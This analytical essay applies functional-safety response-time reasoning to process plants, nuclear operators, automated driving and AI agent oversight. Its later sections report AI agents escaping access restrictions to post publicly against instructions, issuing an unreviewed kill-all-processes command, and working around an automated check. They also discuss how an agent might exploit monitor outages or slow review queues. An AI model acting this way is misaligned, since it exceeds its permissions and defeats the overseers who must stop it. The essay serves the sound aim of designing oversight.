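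A silent failure of the diagnostic tests is most serious in equipment that relies heavily on them. If the tests cover 99% of dangerous failures, 1% go undetected while the tests work, and all go undetected once they stop working. Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics* puts the increase in the undetected rate at up to 99 times. It finds only limited guidance in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, though that edition does require suppliers to state how often the diagnostics fail. The machinery standards go further. ISO 13849 assumes that the diagnostics fail dangerously at no more than half the rate of the safety function. IEC 62061 requires the diagnostics either to be as reliable as the safety function or to be tested themselves, every two years if proof tests are ten years apart.

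The third edition of IEC 61508 addresses this gap. The draft of Part 2 circulated for comment and voting (IEC, 2025) adds clause 7.4.12 on diagnostic functions. Gofore (2025) expects the new edition to clarify how to handle dormant failures in diagnostics and so end a recurring argument between developers and assessors. Under the new edition, software safety requirements must also cover detecting and reporting software faults.

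Another addition, Annex E, contains requirements on common cause failures, in which one event disables several parts. Such failures matter for test intervals because IEC exempts subsystems with a spare channel from the PST limit, and a spare offers no protection against a power fault that can disable both channels.

The published lists of changes mention neither the PST limit nor the factor of 100. The final vote on Part 2 closed on 13 November 2026 and the new edition is still in development (IEC, 2026), so the 2010 rules remain in force.

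## When a person is part of the response

Some safety functions depend on a person. For example, when an alarm sounds, an operator works out what is wrong and closes a valve. The operator has to meet the same deadline as an automatic trip, but people's response times vary far more than a valve's and depend on what else is happening.

### Adding up the stages

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), a conference paper by process safety consultants, divides the response into detection, decision and action. The total time for these steps, plus any equipment delays, must be less than the maximum allowable response time (MART), which runs from the moment the measured quantity reaches the alarm setting to the point of no return. Equipment delays include the time it takes for the operator's action to have an effect.

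Suppose the reactor that loses its cooling has an alarm at 85 °C, and the operator responds by injecting a chemical that stops the reaction. Most of the times in this example are invented, but the five minutes for the decision is the standard allowance that Bridges and colleagues give for a clear alarm in a simple process.

| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The sensor warms up and the alarm sounds | 1 |
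| The operator notices the alarm | 1 |
| The operator decides what to do | 5 |
| The operator starts the injection | 2 |
| The chemical spreads through the reactor | 3 |
| Total | 12 |

If the temperature rises steadily, the reactor takes 12.5 minutes to get from 85 °C to decomposition at 110 °C, so the operator succeeds with half a minute to spare. If the heating accelerates, which is more realistic, the reactor gets there in only 4.2 minutes, which is less time than the operator needs just to decide.

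For a complex process, Bridges and colleagues allow 10 minutes for the decision, which would bring the total to 17 minutes. They base this on research in nuclear control rooms, which suggests that operators have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with at least 10 minutes and a 99% chance with 40. They give the operator no credit if nobody has prepared for the fault.

Without an alarm, detection can take much longer than all the other steps. If operators would notice the problem only on their rounds, which they make every four hours, the estimate has to allow four hours for detection.

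### What a plant has to show

An independent protection layer is a safeguard that process engineers count separately in a risk calculation. Bridges and colleagues follow 2015 guidelines from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, in listing the conditions an operator's response must meet to qualify.

The response has to be independent of whatever caused the problem. If the pressure controller on the vessel in the running example fails, an alarm that relies on it may never sound. An operator whose mistake caused the problem doesn't count as protection against it either, because the fatigue or confusion behind the mistake may still be there.

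The operator also needs written instructions, training and enough time. Bridges and colleagues want a MART of more than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if someone has to go out into the plant. They usually want the MART to be no more than half the process safety time. For the slower reactor, with a process safety time of 16 minutes, the limit would be eight minutes, so the 12-minute response would not qualify.

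Bridges and colleagues assume that even an operator's response that meets every condition fails one time in ten, so it reduces the risk by only a factor of ten. If an operator replaced the vessel's automatic trip, which fails one time in a hundred, the risk of an explosion would rise to ten times the target.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* uses the same threshold. British inspectors treat an alarm and its operator as a low-integrity function if the plant claims a risk reduction factor of up to ten. A plant that claims more has to manage the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511. Company practice has varied more widely. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reported that some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allowed a factor of up to 100.

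A factor of 100 is hard to believe for an operator with other tasks. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) points out that other tasks are almost always under way when an alarm sounds. Other alarms may be sounding too. Digital Refining's *Demystifying alarm management standards* describes plants that assume unrealistically high operator reliability even though their alarm rates exceed the manageable maximum in the industry guides EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2.

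### Testing the operators

Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, suggests that each operator may need to practise the response to each such alarm once a year. The operator often has no time to look up a procedure, so the response has to be second nature.

Three companies used drills to test whether operators could respond to alarms in time. A supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing an alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills covering 12 alarms. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, depending on the alarm. The limits were 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed.

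This is weak evidence for any one alarm. Some alarms had only five drills, and operators who failed one time in ten would still pass all five 59% of the time. But the 98 successes together would be very unlikely at that failure rate. The drills did not test whether operators notice an alarm, because the supervisor handed them the card.

Bridges and colleagues also give a formula for estimating the failure rate without running drills. It multiplies a base error rate of 0.0008 by factors for practice, fatigue, time pressure and other conditions. For an operator who practises once a year under otherwise ideal conditions, the formula gives a failure rate of about 2%. Slight fatigue, which they consider normal in the industry, doubles this to 4%. If the operator also has only about two-thirds of the time the task normally takes, the estimate rises tenfold to 44%, and practising four times a year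 would reduce it only to 19%. The multipliers are rough, but they show why the time allowed should be longer than the average response takes, since people make more mistakes when they have to hurry.

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators are stricter. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says safety systems should start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. The plant's safety case should not depend on an operator doing anything in that time. WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, has a similar rule for reactors. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives example minimums of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

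The figure is a design principle, and ONR says it does not come from an analysis of how long operators need. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms they do not yet understand. The rule requires designers to provide enough automatic protection to get through that period.

An operator's action that begins after 30 minutes still has to finish in the time available. Suppose the control room learns of a fault one minute after it occurs, the operators need ten minutes to respond, and the safety system has to start by minute 50. Under the 30-minute rule, they can begin at minute 31 and finish at minute 41, which leaves a margin of nine minutes. If analysis shows that they need 40 minutes to diagnose this fault, they begin at minute 41 and finish at minute 51, which is one minute too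 late.

WENRA counts the 30 minutes from the event that starts the accident, and ONR counts them from when the operators are told. If a leak goes unnoticed for ten minutes, ONR's period ends ten minutes later than WENRA's. This is much the same disagreement as the one over where the process safety time starts, but ONR's choice makes more sense here because the rule is meant to give people time to think.

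Operators may act sooner to start a safety system before it starts automatically, or to try to restore one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is working correctly while it is still needed. ONR also accepts exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already paying attention to the load, and the right action is always to stop the crane, so a plant may count on the driver to respond in much less than 30 minutes.

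ANSI/ANS-58.8 is a US standard for such decisions. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes the 1984 edition as a set of simple timing tests that designers used early on to choose between an operator and an automatic system. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of the times.

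### A timed trial is only a start

A fire in a nuclear plant can disable the cables that control pumps and valves, so operators may have to go to the equipment and work it by hand. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2007, sets out how to judge whether they can do so in time.

The plant first calculates the time available before the fire causes serious consequences. A randomly chosen crew then carries out the whole response as realistically as possible, including fetching tools and walking to the equipment, while someone times it. If the crew finishes in time, the action is feasible. The NRC calls it reliable only if different crews could repeat it dependably under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not reliable.

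Operators are likely to act faster in the trial than in a real fire, when there may be smoke, water on the floor or a locked door, and the operator may be at the other end of the site or need breathing apparatus. Plants therefore have to show that there is time to spare. NRC found no data for calculating how much, so it asked a panel of experts, whose answers suggested doubling the time measured in the trial. An action that took 15 minutes in the trial would need 30 minutes available. NRC presents the doubling as an illustration and does not require it.

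Estimates made without a trial can be far too low. The NRC reports an extreme case in which planners expected a complex set of actions to take 30 minutes. A fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90, so even doubling the estimate would not have allowed enough time.

The people also have to be free to do the job. The NRC does not let a plant count on the same person to fight the fire and operate the valves, even though that person might have time for either task alone.

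### Handing a car back to its driver

Some cars can drive themselves on certain roads while the driver does something else. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the rules for cars that keep their lane automatically, requires any built-in screen the driver is using for something else, such as watching a film, to switch off as soon as the car issues the demand.

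*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond, with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the regulation's current version raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. A car at that speed travels 98 metres in 2.72 seconds.

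The average time drivers took to take over varied widely between experiments, from 0.69 seconds in the fastest condition to 19.79 in the slowest. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, and drivers who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time. The effect of practice should worry designers, because a driver whose car rarely needs help will usually be out of practice.

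Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers who had three seconds took over in 1.1 seconds on average, and those who had seven took 3.0. A measured takeover time therefore reflects how urgent the situation seemed as well as how fast the driver could respond. The study measured when drivers first braked, steered or pressed a button, but did not assess how well they drove afterwards.

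None of these times is short enough for a steering failure on a tight expressway curve, which leaves about half a second at most.

### Designing for slow responders

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 2.72 seconds is an average of averages, and its standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much those averages differed between experimental conditions. Someone who took it for the spread among drivers could badly underestimate how many respond late. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could take much longer than the averages and that collisions come from the outliers. Spread also tends to grow with the average, with a correlation of 0.82 across the studies.

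One experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite gives both numbers for the same drivers. After a request with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Response times usually have a long tail on the slow side. If these times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, half the drivers would respond within 17.9 seconds and 95% within 37.4 seconds.

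| Deadline | Drivers who are too late |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 40% |
| 30 seconds | 12% |
| 40 seconds | 3.6% |
| 60 seconds | 0.3% |

With a deadline of 30 seconds, the average driver responds with ten seconds to spare, but about one in eight responds too late. Engineers at a process plant could not claim even a tenfold reduction in risk for an operator who was late that often. To cover 95% of drivers, the deadline has to be almost twice the average response time.

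Real drivers would probably do better than 12% if they knew they had only 30 seconds, because the drivers in the experiment had a minute and little reason to hurry. Estimates for the slowest responses are even less certain because they depend on the assumed distribution. A driver who has fallen asleep may not fit any curve drawn from an experiment with alert volunteers, and a longer deadline would not rule out that case.

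### Automatic first, then the person

When people are too slow, Bridges and colleagues suggest redesigning the response, removing the hazard, or installing something faster, such as an automatic trip. A trip is the obvious choice for the accelerating reactor. BMW's self-driving car likewise switches to its fall-back by itself, and emergency operation then gives the driver time to take over.

Automatic trips can shut down a healthy process. Bridges and colleagues value operators partly because operators can recognise false alarms. A plant can keep some of that benefit by giving the operator the first chance to respond. In the slower reactor, an alarm at 85 °C sounds 2.5 minutes before the trip acts at 90 °C. An operator who fixes the cooling in that time avoids a shutdown. Otherwise the trip acts without any input from the operator, so a slow response does no harm. The safety calculation does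 not rely on the operator's response.

Once the trip has acted, the operator must find out why and decide when to restart. That may take hours, which is acceptable as long as the shutdown state is safe and will last. The restart also needs protection, since an operator under pressure to resume production might reset the trip while the coolant pump is still broken. ONR's rule that operators should not be able to override a safety system while it is still needed guards against this.

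## Whether an AI agent has a fault tolerant time

Engineers can work out how fast a car drifts or a reactor heats up, because both obey known physical laws. An AI agent may do anything from correcting a spelling mistake to deleting a company's records, and no physical law sets the pace. Before anyone can apply *D* + *R* < *H* to an agent, they need reason to believe that *H*, the time from the fault to the harm, exists and that they can estimate it. The argument that they can has four premises:

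1. The fault has a recognisable start.
2. People can name the harm it leads to.
3. They can put a lower limit on the time between the two.
4. That limit stays valid while the agent runs.

All four hold fairly well for a stuck valve. For an agent, the answer depends on the task.

### When the fault starts

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat program, but the contest's instructions asked for a public post. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its access and then posted publicly. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's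 AI model Opus 4.7.

If the fault started with the public post, *H* was the time until the first outsider read it, which may have been minutes. If it started when the model began searching for a way out, *H* was more than an hour. A monitor that detected the search would have had most of that hour to stop it, but one that checked only for public posts would have had almost no time.

A subtle defect in code may leave far more time, but it is unclear when the fault begins. Suppose an agent writes a faulty line in a billing program on 1 March, the company releases the program on 15 March, and on 2 April an unusual order makes the program charge the wrong amount. *H* is 32 days if measured from the writing, 18 days from the release, and close to zero from the order. Reviewers who looked at the line on 1 March may have seen nothing wrong with it, so the 1 March start is known only in hindsight.

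Sometimes there may be no single start. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied how a company that develops AI might lose control of the coding agents it uses internally. They point out that established methods such as fault trees assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. For example, reviewers may approve a hundred changes to the company's security rules one at a time, without anyone checking their combined effect.

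Process engineers face a similar problem with a coolant pipe that slowly narrows, and Dearden solves it by starting the timing at the trip point. For an agent, the equivalent would be the first action that breaks a rule a program can check, such as connecting to an address that is not on an approved list. This gives a definite start but leaves out the time before it, and the rule won't catch harm that the agent causes entirely through permitted actions.

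A more basic objection is that harm can arise when nothing is broken. Car engineers have a separate standard for this, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. Simkin (2021) summarises it as covering hazards that come from gaps in the specification or from the system's limited performance. A camera that works as designed may still miss a stop sign in fog. OpenAI's model had two conflicting instructions, which looks like a gap in the specification, but getting past its restrictions went well beyond choosing the wrong instruction.

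The inequality can cover such cases because it requires only a moment from which the danger develops. A reactor's process safety time can start when a pump seizes, even if every controller is working, and a car's deadline could likewise start when the fog hides the sign. Detection is harder because a self-test checks for broken parts and would pass both the camera and the model, so a monitor has to judge the behaviour itself.

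### What counts as the harm

Carlucci and colleagues list six losses that such a company would consider unacceptable. One is the loss of proprietary information, which can end the interval at a definite moment, such as when an outsider obtains a copy. Another is the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code, which can develop gradually without a dramatic failure.

Loss of control is also a poor end point because its definition already depends on *H*. Carlucci and colleagues define it as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an agent's changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm, which is *H*. Losing control in this sense means that *D* + *R* has become longer than *H*, so it cannot also be the event that ends *H*. Overseers have to name a more specific harm that would follow, such as customers being unable to reach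 their accounts.

They also have to decide how much of it is too much, just as truck makers have to agree on how far a truck may move by itself. The public post could have become harmful when the first outsider read it, when a competitor first used the method, or when OpenAI lost some advantage it cared about. A withdrawal after 20 minutes might be too late by the first standard but in time by the last.

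Closing a valve in time makes the vessel safe, but withdrawing a post only stops new readers from finding it. Anyone who has already copied it still has the copy, so process engineers would call the withdrawal mitigation rather than prevention. The harm seems to have been mild in this case because the post disclosed a better way to train a small model. If it had disclosed customers' medical records, the harm would have been much worse and withdrawing the post would have been no more effective.

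### The shortest time

Some commands leave no time for a reviewer to intervene. In another of OpenAI's examples, many of a model's processes had hung, and the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, and OpenAI judged the incident low severity. If it had taken effect, it would have finished long before any reviewer could respond, and any unsaved data in those processes would have been lost.

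For such a command, the check has to come before execution, just as the design of BMW's car has to prevent violations of the safety goals whose interval is 0 ms. The command cannot affect files or processes while it waits, so a slow check delays the agent's work but does not allow harm. If an agent issues 200 commands an hour and each check takes 30 seconds, an hour's commands need 100 minutes of checking, so it makes sense to reserve the check for commands that people cannot undo.

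A serious objection is that an agent with broad access to a computer has a fault tolerant time interval close to zero. The interval is a minimum over all situations, and such an agent can nearly always do something irreversible. An interval that short would rule out every monitor that responds after the agent has acted.

The best reply is to set a separate interval for each class of action and permission, just as BMW's engineers set one for each of a car's safety goals. The figures in the table are invented.

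| The agent may | Harm | Shortest time | What guarantees the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code that ships after a three-day freeze | Customers run faulty software | 3 days | The release system rejects edits during the freeze |
| Delete files that go to an archive for a week | Permanent loss of data | 7 days | The agent cannot empty the archive |
| Send email that the server holds for ten minutes | An outsider reads it | 10 minutes | The agent cannot bypass the server |
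| Post on a public website | An outsider copies the post | Seconds | Nothing |
| Delete files that have no backup | Permanent loss of data | None | Nothing |

A monitor that takes an hour would be fast enough for only the first two permissions. The others need a faster monitor, a longer delay or a check before execution.

The table also addresses part of the difficulty with subtle defects. Nobody knows when the agent will write a faulty line, but the line cannot hurt customers until it ships. The freeze gives reviewers at least three days, even if the agent makes the edit at the last permitted moment. Without a freeze, a fortnightly release would guarantee reviewers no time, because the agent might make its edit a minute before the release. Three days may still be too short to find the defect, but that is a problem with detection rather than with the deadline.

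The interval has to apply to everything the agent can do with its permissions combined. If the agent can both edit code and start a release, for example, the three days shrink to the time a release takes. OpenAI makes a related point about long-running models, whose steps can each look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

An agent may also gain a permission it was not meant to have. If gaining it takes a time *E*, and the permission allows harm after a further time *H*′, the harm can come as early as *E* + *H*′. For OpenAI's model, *E* was one hour and *H*′ was short. Someone who relied on the restriction to Slack would have set no deadline for public posts, but the actual deadline was a little over an hour.

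### Whether the limit lasts

Earlier models in the same contest could not find a way to post publicly and gave up, so for them *E* was in effect unlimited. With the new model it fell to an hour, although the task had not changed. A new model can also shorten the interval by working faster. An agent that needs 120 commands to cause some harm takes an hour at 30 seconds a command, but only ten minutes at five seconds.

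The hour is also a single measurement. OpenAI notes that when it replays an earlier session, the model does not always take the same actions, partly because its behaviour is random. Suppose someone measures how long a model takes to do something harmful in *n* separate runs under the same conditions. The next run is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it will be the fastest yet is

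1 / (*n* + 1)

This probability is one in two after one run and about 5% after 20. Reducing it to one in a thousand takes 999 runs, which all go out of date when the developer changes the model. The engineers who estimated when a car would leave its lane could check a handful of simulations against geometry, but an agent's overseers have no comparable formula. A delay that they enforce themselves, such as the freeze or the archive, therefore gives a much firmer limit than any measurement of how slow the agent is.

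Plant operators face a milder version of this problem when they change how a plant runs, and they re-estimate the process safety time. OpenAI did something similar after failures had occurred. It paused access to the model, built new tests from those failures, added safeguards and then restored limited access. Carlucci and colleagues want safeguards to meet or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.

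That requires someone with the authority to remove permissions when an interval turns out shorter than expected. In AI developers' public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could expand an agent's deployment but none that could reduce it. They caution that developers may have such a role without describing it publicly.

### Autonomy time

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a formula for how long a chain of AI systems can work before a person has to intervene. It assumes that the quality of the output, meaning the share that is correct, slowly drifts down towards a required minimum. The average time until it gets there is

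autonomy time = buffer / drift rate

where

buffer = best sustainable quality − required quality − loss from complexity

The loss from complexity grows with the number of unpredictable choices in the workflow, which Azevedo measures in bits.

The worked case is a partly real, partly reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items. One AI system writes code, another reviews it, three checks run in parallel, and a final step decides whether to accept the result. The best sustainable quality is 0.86 and the required quality is 0.75. The workflow has 2.3 bits of complexity, and each bit lowers quality by about 0.02, or 0.046 in total. This leaves a buffer of 0.064. With a drift of 0.012 per time unit, the autonomy time is about 5.3 units, or a little over five weeks if the unit is a week.

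This is an average time, but a safety deadline has to be a minimum. Azevedo models the decline as a steady drift with random fluctuations. If the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.02 over one time unit (an invented figure), the quality would first fall below the limit before a human check at 5.3 units in about 63% of cases, and before a check at 1.5 units in about 5%. The model has no minimum time above zero, so overseers would have to choose what chance of a late check they could accept.

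The interval also doesn't end when harm occurs. At a quality of 0.86, 14% of the output is already wrong, and one of those errors could be an irreversible command issued on the first day. The formula is closer to Dearden's allowance for valves that slow down with age than to a process safety time. It could help decide how often to re-examine a workflow, but not how quickly to stop a dangerous action.

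Even for that purpose, the formula makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the drift is constant, that the reviewer catches a fixed share of errors, and that the agents do not adapt to the reviewer. Azevedo tested it only in simulations built on the same theory, where it overestimated the time by about 20%. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce 5.3 units to about 4.4. A company that recorded only corrected results could also miss a decline in the underlying AI system. In the worked case, the reviewing stage was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after it.

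### An agent that picks its moment

A valve is no more likely to stick when the operator is away, and much of the reliability arithmetic in functional safety depends on this. Running the pressure vessel for a week without its trip carries little risk only because the controller fails rarely and at random. An agent pursuing a goal might notice that its monitor was down and act then, so the chance of a harmful action during the outage could be close to one, however short the outage was.

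This objection affects the deadline less than it affects the probabilities. *H* is the shortest time over all situations, so an agent cannot shorten it by choosing a bad moment, provided that the estimate included that moment. But engineers routinely leave out situations they consider too unlikely, and an agent might seek those out. It might also act in ways that are harder to recognise, which would lengthen *D* without changing *H*. So for an agent that may be working against its overseers, the least safe rules to borrow are those that depend on how rarely protection is needed, including the long intervals between tests of low-demand equipment.

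How far today's agents behave this way is a separate question. In another of OpenAI's examples, an automated check blocked the model, and the model found a way past it. A stuck valve does not work around obstacles, so it would be a mistake to treat this behaviour as a random fault. But the model openly told the user that it was getting around the check, and it did not wait for a better opportunity. The example is good evidence that an agent may work around its safeguards, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent would time its actions to avoid them.

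### Timing in the safety standards for AI

Two documents extend functional safety to AI components. The one for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle, which fits the rule that only the item has a fault tolerant time interval and each component gets a share of it. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and is changing too quickly for the document to set detailed requirements.

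*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how a deadline can be translated into a different kind of requirement for an AI component. A car has to recognise a stop sign early enough to stop comfortably. Engineers use the car's top speed, its worst-case braking and the camera's frame rate to derive a requirement that the component detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

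If the car is travelling at 80 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 62 metres to stop, which leaves 18 metres, or 0.8 seconds, to detect the sign and start braking. If the 95% is an average over many signs, a component could meet it by detecting 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none. The car would then miss the deadline for the twentieth sign and drive past it. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, and the component should ultimately be checked against that number.

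ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives more general guidance on AI in safety functions. It reviews the software techniques in IEC 61508 and includes guaranteed maximum response times and worst-case execution time analysis among those that suit AI. Both limit how long the computation takes, so they help with *D* and *R*, but *H* still has to come from the hazard analysis. They are practical for a network that does the same amount of work on every image. An agent, however, may take ten steps or ten thousand, so a guarantee would have to come from a cut-off that stops it after a set time.

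The guidance also requires the monitor of a system that cannot change course instantly to detect a problem while the system can still reach a safe state. The drifting car likewise had to start correcting before it reached the edge of its lane. After an irreversible command has run, the system can no longer reach a safe state.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well existing safety standards can deal with it. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II, which needs additional methods, or Class III, for which no adequate methods were known in 2024. An agent built on a large language model would presumably belong in one of these two classes. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is in preparation. Work on Part 1, which covers requirements, began in May 2024, and voting on a draft of Part 3, which gives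 examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

An example in TR 5469 shows how an interval can shrink unnoticed. An AI model uses a distance sensor to judge whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If the factory speeds the machine up, the operator needs to stand further away, but the sensor readings look the same and the model keeps approving the old distance. TR 5469 recommends planning for such changes during development, with a protocol that lists the events that could trigger a change and the actions to take. For an agent, the protocol could list a new model, a new tool or a wider permission as triggers, and require approval before every consequential action until someone has re-estimated the intervals.

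## Fitting detection, review and stopping into an agent's deadline

Once an agent's overseers know the deadline for each class of action, they have to add up the time taken by every step between the action and the point where it can no longer cause harm. For an agent that runs commands on a company's computers, there are usually six steps. The computer logs the action, and a monitor reads the log and raises an alert. A second program or an analyst sorts the alerts by urgency, which security teams call triage. A person decides whether to intervene, a stop command halts the agent, and someone reverses what the agent has already done. Logging and monitoring make up *D*, and the other four steps make up *R*.

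### A budget that passes for files and fails for email

This example uses two permissions from the previous section. The agent can delete files, which stay in an archive for seven days, and it can send email, which the server holds for ten minutes. All the times here are invented.

| Link | Deleted files | Email |
|---|---|---|
| The action reaches the log | 1 min | 1 min |
| The monitor raises an alert | 2 min | 2 min |
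| Triage | 5 min | 5 min |
| A person decides | 20 min | 20 min |
| The stop command takes effect | 1 min | 1 min |
| Someone restores the files or clears the mail queue | 180 min | 1 min |
| Total | 209 min | 30 min |
| Deadline | 7 days | 10 min |

Detection, review and stopping easily meet the deadline for the files. Even if the alert comes on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, 63 hours later, more than four days remain. For the email, the same steps are about seven times as fast but miss the deadline by 20 minutes.

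If the agent queues six emails a minute, it has queued 174 by the time it stops. When someone clears the queue a minute later, about 120 have already left the server and the other 54 can be deleted. Stopping the agent alone would not have kept those 54 from going out, because the server sends whatever is in its queue whether or not the agent is running.

Having the alert freeze the mail queue automatically would help more than a faster monitor, because the steps after the alert take 27 minutes by themselves. Logging, monitoring and a one-minute freeze take four minutes in total, and a person can then decide without a deadline whether to release the emails. Process plants do the same when a trip acts first and the operator finds out why afterwards.

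The wait for a human reviewer can also grow because alerts arrive more often, even if nobody works more slowly. Suppose one reviewer spends 15 minutes on an average alert, with some taking much longer, and alerts arrive at random. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 15 minutes at two alerts an hour, 45 minutes at three, and 2 hours and 15 minutes at 3.6. The 80% rise from two to 3.6 alerts an hour makes the wait nine times as long. Reviewing severe alerts first shortens their wait, provided that they are correctly identified during triage.

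Humans have reviewed fairly few cases. Carlucci and colleagues cite figures from the developers' own documents of about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months at OpenAI, or roughly seven a day, and about 30 reviewed summaries a week at Anthropic. Reviewers can keep up only because automatic filters first discard most of the monitors' alerts.

### The stop command that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods from systems safety to an invented but typical AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. They based its safeguards on public documents, mainly those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The methods are used to find hazards that arise from how people, software and procedures interact, even when no part has failed.

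Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) deals most directly with timing. It represents an organisation as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and analysts use it to identify how each command could be unsafe. A command may be missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or applied for too short or too long. In this company, the safety team's command to kill a running copy of the agent is unsafe if it arrives after the agent has produced harmful output.

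According to the analysis, this lateness has several causes, which arise at different stages of the process. The signal may be delayed before it reaches the team, or buried among routine data. The team may recognise the danger but lose time to the company's decision procedure. Or the order may reach the agent promptly, but after an automated pipeline has already passed on the harmful output. A company that measured only how fast its kill command works would miss all of these causes.

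Carlucci and colleagues call the general hazard one of operational velocity exceeding the time needed for detection and intervention, and derive three constraints from it:

- SC-6a: detection and intervention must be faster than the agent for any action that matters to safety.
- SC-6b: if they are slower, the system must detect this and either slow the agent down or hold its output until oversight catches up.
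- SC-6c: if the agent has outpaced its overseers and caused losses, the company must halt it, audit everything it did in that period and repair the harm. It must also change the design so that the gap cannot recur before the agent resumes work.

As worded, SC-6a requires a time to be shorter than a speed. If it means that overseers must finish before the agent's next action, it is too strict for files that stay in an archive for a week and too lenient for a command that does its harm immediately. Applying *D* + *R* < *H* to each class of action expresses the intention better. SC-6b also requires the company to notice when it has fallen behind, which the inequality does not cover. To do that, the company has to keep timing its own alerts and interventions.

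The second method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), treats published safety policies as a description of how control is supposed to work and looks for what is missing. It found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The policies named no role responsible for four tasks, including pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops. If a company really has nobody with that authority, the time needed for a human decision includes the time needed to find somebody willing to make it.

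The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks at how safeguards that work as designed can weaken through ordinary use. Monitoring in this company runs after a session ends, so the monitor's risk score may arrive after a reviewer has accepted the agent's code. As agents produce more code, the same reviewers have more to check, while engineers accumulate exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything. A new model can make the monitor's settings out of date overnight. A handling time measured at launch may therefore no longer be accurate a year later, just as Dearden's valves slow down with age.

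FRAM also identified two ways reviews can get worse without getting slower. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. And as agents write more of the tests and documentation, their habits become the standard by which people judge the agents' later work.

These findings are possibilities, with no estimate of how often they occur. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and group them into about 30 types. FRAM also assumes everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its overseers.

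### From half an hour after the session to an hour after the alert

OpenAI has published more about its monitoring times than most developers have. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI described a monitor in March 2026 that reviewed its internal coding agents' interactions within 30 minutes of completion. The monitor assigned each interaction a category and a severity, and sent suspicious cases to people.

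The 30 minutes start when the interaction ends, but some agents work for hours or a whole day. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into an eight-hour session, the review may come 8 hours and 20 minutes later. That is soon enough for files in a week-long archive, but for most faster harms this monitor could only help limit the damage. In July, OpenAI described a monitor for long-running models that can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it after a false alarm.

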